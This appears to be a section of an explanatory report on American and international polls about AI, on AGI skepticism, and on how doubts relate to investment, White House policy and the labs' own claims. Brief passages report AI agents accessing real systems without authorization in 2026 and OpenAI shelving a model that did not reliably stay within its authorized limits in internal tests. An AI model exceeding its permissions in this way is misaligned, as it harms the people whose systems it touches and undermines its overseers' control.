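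Questions about companies come closer to measuring distrust alone. In 2026, 27 percent of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent the year before. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 percent. In a poll released on September 30, Quinnipiac University found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none.

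But in the same September poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some may have been thinking of an incompetent system in charge of weapons, but the fear makes more sense for people who expect AI to become powerful.

In the February YouGov poll, 54 percent said companies were investing too much in AI, 22 percent said the right amount, and 4 percent said too little. Some of those who said "too much" probably thought AI was overhyped, but others may have expected the investment to succeed and cost them their jobs. In the same poll, 63 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

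### Jobs, privacy and data centers

Seventy percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would probably reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025, and Gallup's figure for the next ten years was 79 percent. These answers suggest that many people think AI is capable, but they don't prove it, because a company can replace workers with software that does the job badly. People were less worried about their own work, with only 30 percent of employed adults telling Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete.

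Public opinion of AI varies widely by subject. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. Respondents said what effect they expected AI to have on various areas of life over the next ten years. For medical research, 57 percent expected a positive effect and 16 percent a negative one. For jobs, the figures were 12 and 58 percent, and for privacy, 6 and 69 percent. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs.

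Most of Annenberg's respondents took part both times, so its surveys can also show whether different complaints rise together. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Data centers have local costs, such as higher electricity bills, that have little to do with whether AI works. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* similarly treats opposition to data centers and fear of extinction as separate kinds of hostility.

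People's explanations in their own words support this. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed them in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Of the 57 percent of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high, 27 percent cited the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18 percent inaccurate information, 17 percent loss of control and 9 percent job losses. Only inaccuracy is mainly a complaint that AI does its work badly, and about one in ten of everyone Pew surveyed raised it.

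Pew's comparison of the public with AI experts is probably the most quoted evidence that ordinary people are unimpressed. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and, separately, about 1,000 experts. The table combines figures from the interview with Yam and from *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), a local news report.

| View of AI | Experts (percent) | Public (percent) |
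|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69 | 21 |
| Will benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Will harm them personally | 15 | 43 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |

These questions ask whether AI will be good for people, and someone who expects AGI next year could still give the most pessimistic answer to each of them. Another result comes closer to showing doubt about the technology. Yam said that 74 percent of experts, but only 17 percent of the public, thought AI would make people more productive, though that depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. As she pointed out, the experts also work in the field, so they had reasons to be hopeful. A third of the public weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them personally, so the public's views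 look less settled than the table suggests.

### Beyond the United States

Polls in other countries mostly concern risk and regulation. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that, depending on the country, 45 to 51 percent agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that developers should pause, while 31 to 40 percent wanted work on more powerful systems to continue. In every country, a majority saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

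The American figures show how much such results depend on wording. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, or 63 percent in all. When YouGov asked a few months earlier about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, only 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. The Blaze's poll, taken in September, followed widely reported warnings from Anthropic staff, which may have raised its numbers. But someone who sees a one in ten chance of catastrophe could also choose "moderate risk" in that poll and disagree with Yudkowsky in YouGov's.

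Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers many more countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 of them, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. These opinions about governments provide almost no evidence about whether people in those countries expect AGI.

### Does the public believe the hype?

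Pew came closest to asking this in 2025, when it asked Americans whether people were making AI a bigger or smaller deal than it really is. According to Yam, 36 percent thought people were describing AI about right and 36 percent thought they were making too little of it. At most 28 percent could therefore have called it overhyped, and some of those were presumably unsure. The result suggests that most people don't dismiss the excitement, but it doesn't show that the public accepts what executives say about AGI, because "a big deal" can mean dangerous as well as capable.

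Polls show that most Americans reject only one part of the AI companies' message: that AI will be good for them and that its makers deserve their trust. They are divided on AI's ability. More of them rate its reasoning below the human level than at or above it, but by only five percentage points, and far more are surprised by how fast AI is developing than by how slowly.

No pollster appears to have asked a national sample whether it believes the companies' central claim, that AGI has arrived or is a few years away. Recent poll questions about AI's abilities tend to concern a single task. In November 2026, for instance, YouGov asked Americans whether AI would solve math problems that the best mathematicians can't (YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026)). It also asked Britons whether cancer specialists or an AI program would be better at spotting early breast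 cancer (YouGov's *Which do you think is more likely to be better at accurately* (2026)).

A good version of the missing question would define AGI and ask whether people believe a claim that it will arrive by a specific date. Half the sample, chosen at random, could see the claim without a source, and the other half could see it attributed to the head of an AI company. The first half's answers would measure doubt about the technology, and the difference between the halves would show how much distrust of the speaker adds to that doubt.

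## What has skepticism changed in investment, policy and the laboratories' own claims?

Since GPT-5's launch in August 2025, the heads of AI companies have talked about AGI differently, investors have argued about a bubble, and American officials have cited doubts about AGI in defense of their policies. Skeptics had wanted some of this for years. But these changes have other plausible causes, such as contracts, chip sales and rivalry with China, and often the only link to skepticism is timing.

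### OpenAI's use of the word

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying the term wasn't useful. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described a wider move away from the term.

Altman went further a few days before the launch of Astra in September 2026, when the Sources podcast asked how he felt about AGI. Information Age reported that he called it an "irrelevant marketing term". *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a Guardian article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, gives a fuller and slightly softer wording. Altman said that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term, and that he "was going to say" it was like an irrelevant marketing term.

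His colleague Greg Brockman was much keener on it. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters at the launch, according to TechTrenches, a technology site. When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's official account avoided the term and listed benchmark results, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

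Altman's complaint is close to the one Hanna and Bender made in 2025, but there is no evidence that he got it from them or from any other skeptic. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is a likelier explanation for some of the change. Under the old agreement, reaching AGI could have released OpenAI from sharing revenue with Microsoft. TechTrenches reports that the two companies removed this provision in April 2026, and Brockman mentioned the change when reporters pressed him. Executives could then say that AGI had arrived without starting a dispute over revenue.

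Altman was also still confident in the technology. The day before the launch, he made much the same promise as before without using the word, telling Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

### Share prices after Huang's announcement

Huang made his September announcement on a Sunday, and American markets were closed the next day for Labor Day. Roytburg reports that on Tuesday Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent, while SoftBank's rose 2 percent and CoreWeave's rose 15 percent.

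These price movements are weak evidence of whether investors believed him. Astra had come out the previous Thursday, so Tuesday's prices also reflected several days of reviews and other news. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought investors were responding to Astra by buying the companies most dependent on OpenAI. He described Nvidia as a share that traders sell to raise money for such purchases. On his account, investors could have been impressed by the model without taking any view on AGI.

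The economist Basil Halperin thinks real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better place to look. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. Economists often write the relationship like this:

*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect, and *θ* is how strongly they prefer steady spending to spending that jumps later. If *θ* is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the real interest rate, which is Halperin's rule of thumb. If investors believed the AI executives who talk about growth of 10 percent, real rates should be near 10 percent too.

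Higher rates can also push share prices down, because they make distant profits worth less today. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 now at an interest rate of 2 percent, but only $39 at 10 percent. So Nvidia's shares could fall if investors became convinced that AGI was imminent but didn't raise their profit forecasts enough to compensate.

Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centers, but he says Astra added hardly anything. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed down for weeks. He reads this as a sign that investors were disappointed by the models, but he says investors who fear AI might also move their money into Treasuries,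 which would lower yields too.

A survey Halperin helped run suggests a less dramatic explanation for interest rates. Most respondents, from ordinary people to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. By his rule, that would raise real rates by half a point, which would be hard to distinguish from the other causes of a three-point rise. Investors seem to share the skeptics' doubts about explosive economic growth, but there's no evidence that the doubts came from the skeptics.

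### AGI and the bubble

Talk of an AI bubble grew louder after GPT-5, and disappointment with the model may have made investors more nervous. *Jensen Huang doesn’t care about Sam Altman’s AI hype fears* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg had begun to acknowledge that the warnings might have some merit, while Huang dismissed them. Yet when Altman admitted in August that OpenAI had botched GPT-5's launch, he still predicted that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centers (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

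Doubts about AGI matter to this debate because some investment in AI depends on what future models will do. The Next Web reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers. If OpenAI's prospects worsened, Nvidia could lose money on both its stake and its chip sales to OpenAI. Huang's September post was a reply to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" while Crusoe was raising about $3 billion. A lender who doubts that claim has a reason to ask for better terms.

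Someone can expect AGI soon and still think AI companies' shares are too expensive. Halperin compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Uber and Lyft, which earn money but compete too hard to be as profitable as Google or Apple. A crash would show that investors had paid too much, but not that the technology had fallen short.

### GPT-5 and the White House

On August 9, 2025, two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes. He said people had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he wrote, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks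 is correct* (2025), he also called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

The post refers to "the latest releases of AI models" without naming GPT-5, so only its timing links it to GPT-5's reception. Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, soon wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had good evidence that no take-off had begun by August 2025, but hardly anyone had predicted one by then. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, put the take-off two years later. A close race between five companies also doesn't show that any of them is progressing slowly. Sacks admitted that the situation could change. Writing on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed Sacks's post but said that he liked GPT-5, and he rejected only the more extreme predictions of disaster or utopia. Krishnan's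 version was much harder to defend, since one model can't prove that AGI is many years away.

A week after GPT-5's launch, Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that officials would feel less urgency about preparing for advanced AI. It argued that the public had wrongly inferred a slowdown from a badly named product, since GPT-5 was on METR's trend. In 2023 Altman had told Congress that releasing models gradually gave institutions time to adapt. Transformer said this had mostly worked, but that a release people found disappointing could have the opposite effect.

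GPT-5 probably did not change what the administration did. The White House had published its AI Action Plan on July 23, two weeks before the launch, and the House of Representatives had already voted for a moratorium on state AI laws. Sacks had a new argument for an existing policy. In January 2026 he was still warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose its lead, according to Fortune (2026).

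By September 2026 the laboratories themselves were asking for someone to slow the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that "we can't pause", because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Thirteen months earlier, another official had opposed alarm on the grounds that AGI was overhyped. The two were answering different questions, but the resistance to slowing down evidently didn't depend on doubts about AGI.

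### Skeptics who want stricter rules

Marcus also thinks the talk of imminent AGI was wrong, and he wants governments to do more. He complains that such talk distracts from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography made without people's consent. He wrote in March 2026 that even 10 to 20 years would not be much time to make AGI safe.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale but thinks the pursuit of it does real damage. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about whom they hurt. In another post, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he welcomed Marcus's call for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products and suggested that Congress should act next.

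Other people who distrust the warnings worry instead that fear and regulation of AI will protect large companies from competition. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, worried that heavy regulation would leave a market only the biggest companies could afford to enter, according to CMSWire.

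Newport and Ng could agree about when AGI will arrive and still vote differently on a bill, because they disagree about how much harm present systems do and who would benefit from new rules. In 2026, AI agents accessed real systems without authorization, which Fortune (2026) links to record public anxiety. This access caused harm even though there was no agreement that AGI had arrived, so a legislator can regulate what agents may access without first settling the argument about AGI.

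### Did the warnings feed the race?

In March 2026 Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, accused people who warn of imminent AGI of speeding up the AI development they wanted to slow. His main example was the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI. Marcus argues that warnings from people outside the companies worked as free publicity, persuading investors that the companies were about to build something of immense value and the White House that language models were critical to national survival. In his account, the companies became rich and powerful as a result, and governments wanted the technology for themselves.

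Marcus was writing just after a dispute in which Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Let's Be Evil* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026) recounts that Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI said it would make a deal instead. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that those issuing warnings never considered what this particular government would do with a technology they had described as "the hinge of history".

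The Pentagon dispute is weak evidence for this. Marcus cites nothing from Hegseth or his staff showing that warnings about AGI influenced them. Software that can sort through surveillance data is useful to a defense department whether or not AGI is near. Sacks called AGI overhyped and still wanted America to win the AI race, so officials can want to race without believing the warnings.

Marcus would have a better case if he relied on how the laboratories began. Elon Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what others might do with advanced AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Both companies became leaders in the AI race. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) made a similar charge two years before Marcus, describing some of those who warn of extinction as among the industry's biggest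 champions. This history shows that fear of AI can lead people to build it. It's less clear that the companies needed outside campaigners to make them rich, since people were also paying for their products.

Tegmark doesn't appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one came three months before Marcus's essay, when the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Helen Toner, Daniel Kokotajlo and others for MIT Technology Review. The title of Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* suggests that the disappointments of 2025 hadn't changed their minds. They worry that AI could become good enough to be dangerous, which a missed forecast doesn't rule out.

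This answers Mock, who treats failed forecasts as a reason to dismiss the forecasters, better than it answers Marcus. Marcus agrees that society should prepare, but he thinks exaggerated dates will make people stop listening before real AGI arrives. Transformer had described the opposite danger, that people would relax because one model was disappointing. Both dangers are plausible, and a warning that gives an honest range of dates would reduce the first without much increasing the second.

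### Are the laboratories' warnings marketing?

Skeptics make a harsher charge, that the companies use the dangers of AI to promote themselves. In June 2026 Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, told them to stop the "doom trolling". His recent example was Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, which discussed systems that might design their own successors and bring "enormous good". West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) recalls his joke that the company deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing. A reader on Newport's site thought that AI companies advertise the harm their products do for the same reason fossil fuel companies hid theirs, to attract investment.

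Some warnings do sound like advertisements. In the same interview where he promised much more capable models, Altman said the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". An investor could hear both remarks as reasons to buy shares. But a company can benefit from a warning and still believe it.

There is good evidence that many of the laboratories' staff believe the warnings about AI. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, two current employees publicly supported some of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,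 which would be an odd admission if the warnings were marketing. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, so his warning probably cost him money.

A company can use its employees' sincere fears to sell its products, so a better test than their sincerity is whether the company gives anything up. On Astra's launch day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had to be willing to slow down or stop scaling if it wasn't confident enough in its safety. Three days later he published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

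OpenAI had already paused some training that summer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described a two-week pause in the training that prepares its models for release and a longer hold, lifted on August 28, on its largest planned run. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after lifting the hold. They also followed security failures that could have brought lawsuits or regulation, so a company with no fear of human extinction might have done the same.

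OpenAI cut back further in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

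OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that was nearly ready for sale is hard to explain as a marketing stunt, because the company gave up revenue, at least for a while, and the public learned that its newest model didn't reliably follow limits. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI took this fault seriously, but much weaker evidence about extinction or AGI. Business customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its permissions even if it were no smarter than the last one.

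Signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, as Pachocki did, was a smaller sacrifice. The letter asked the US government to pace AI development. A government limit would bind OpenAI's rivals as well, so a company could support one without fear of falling behind, and the company in the lead might benefit. A limit on the most advanced models would first restrict the companies that build them, including OpenAI, which fits poorly with Ng's theory that the big laboratories want rules to keep out small competitors.
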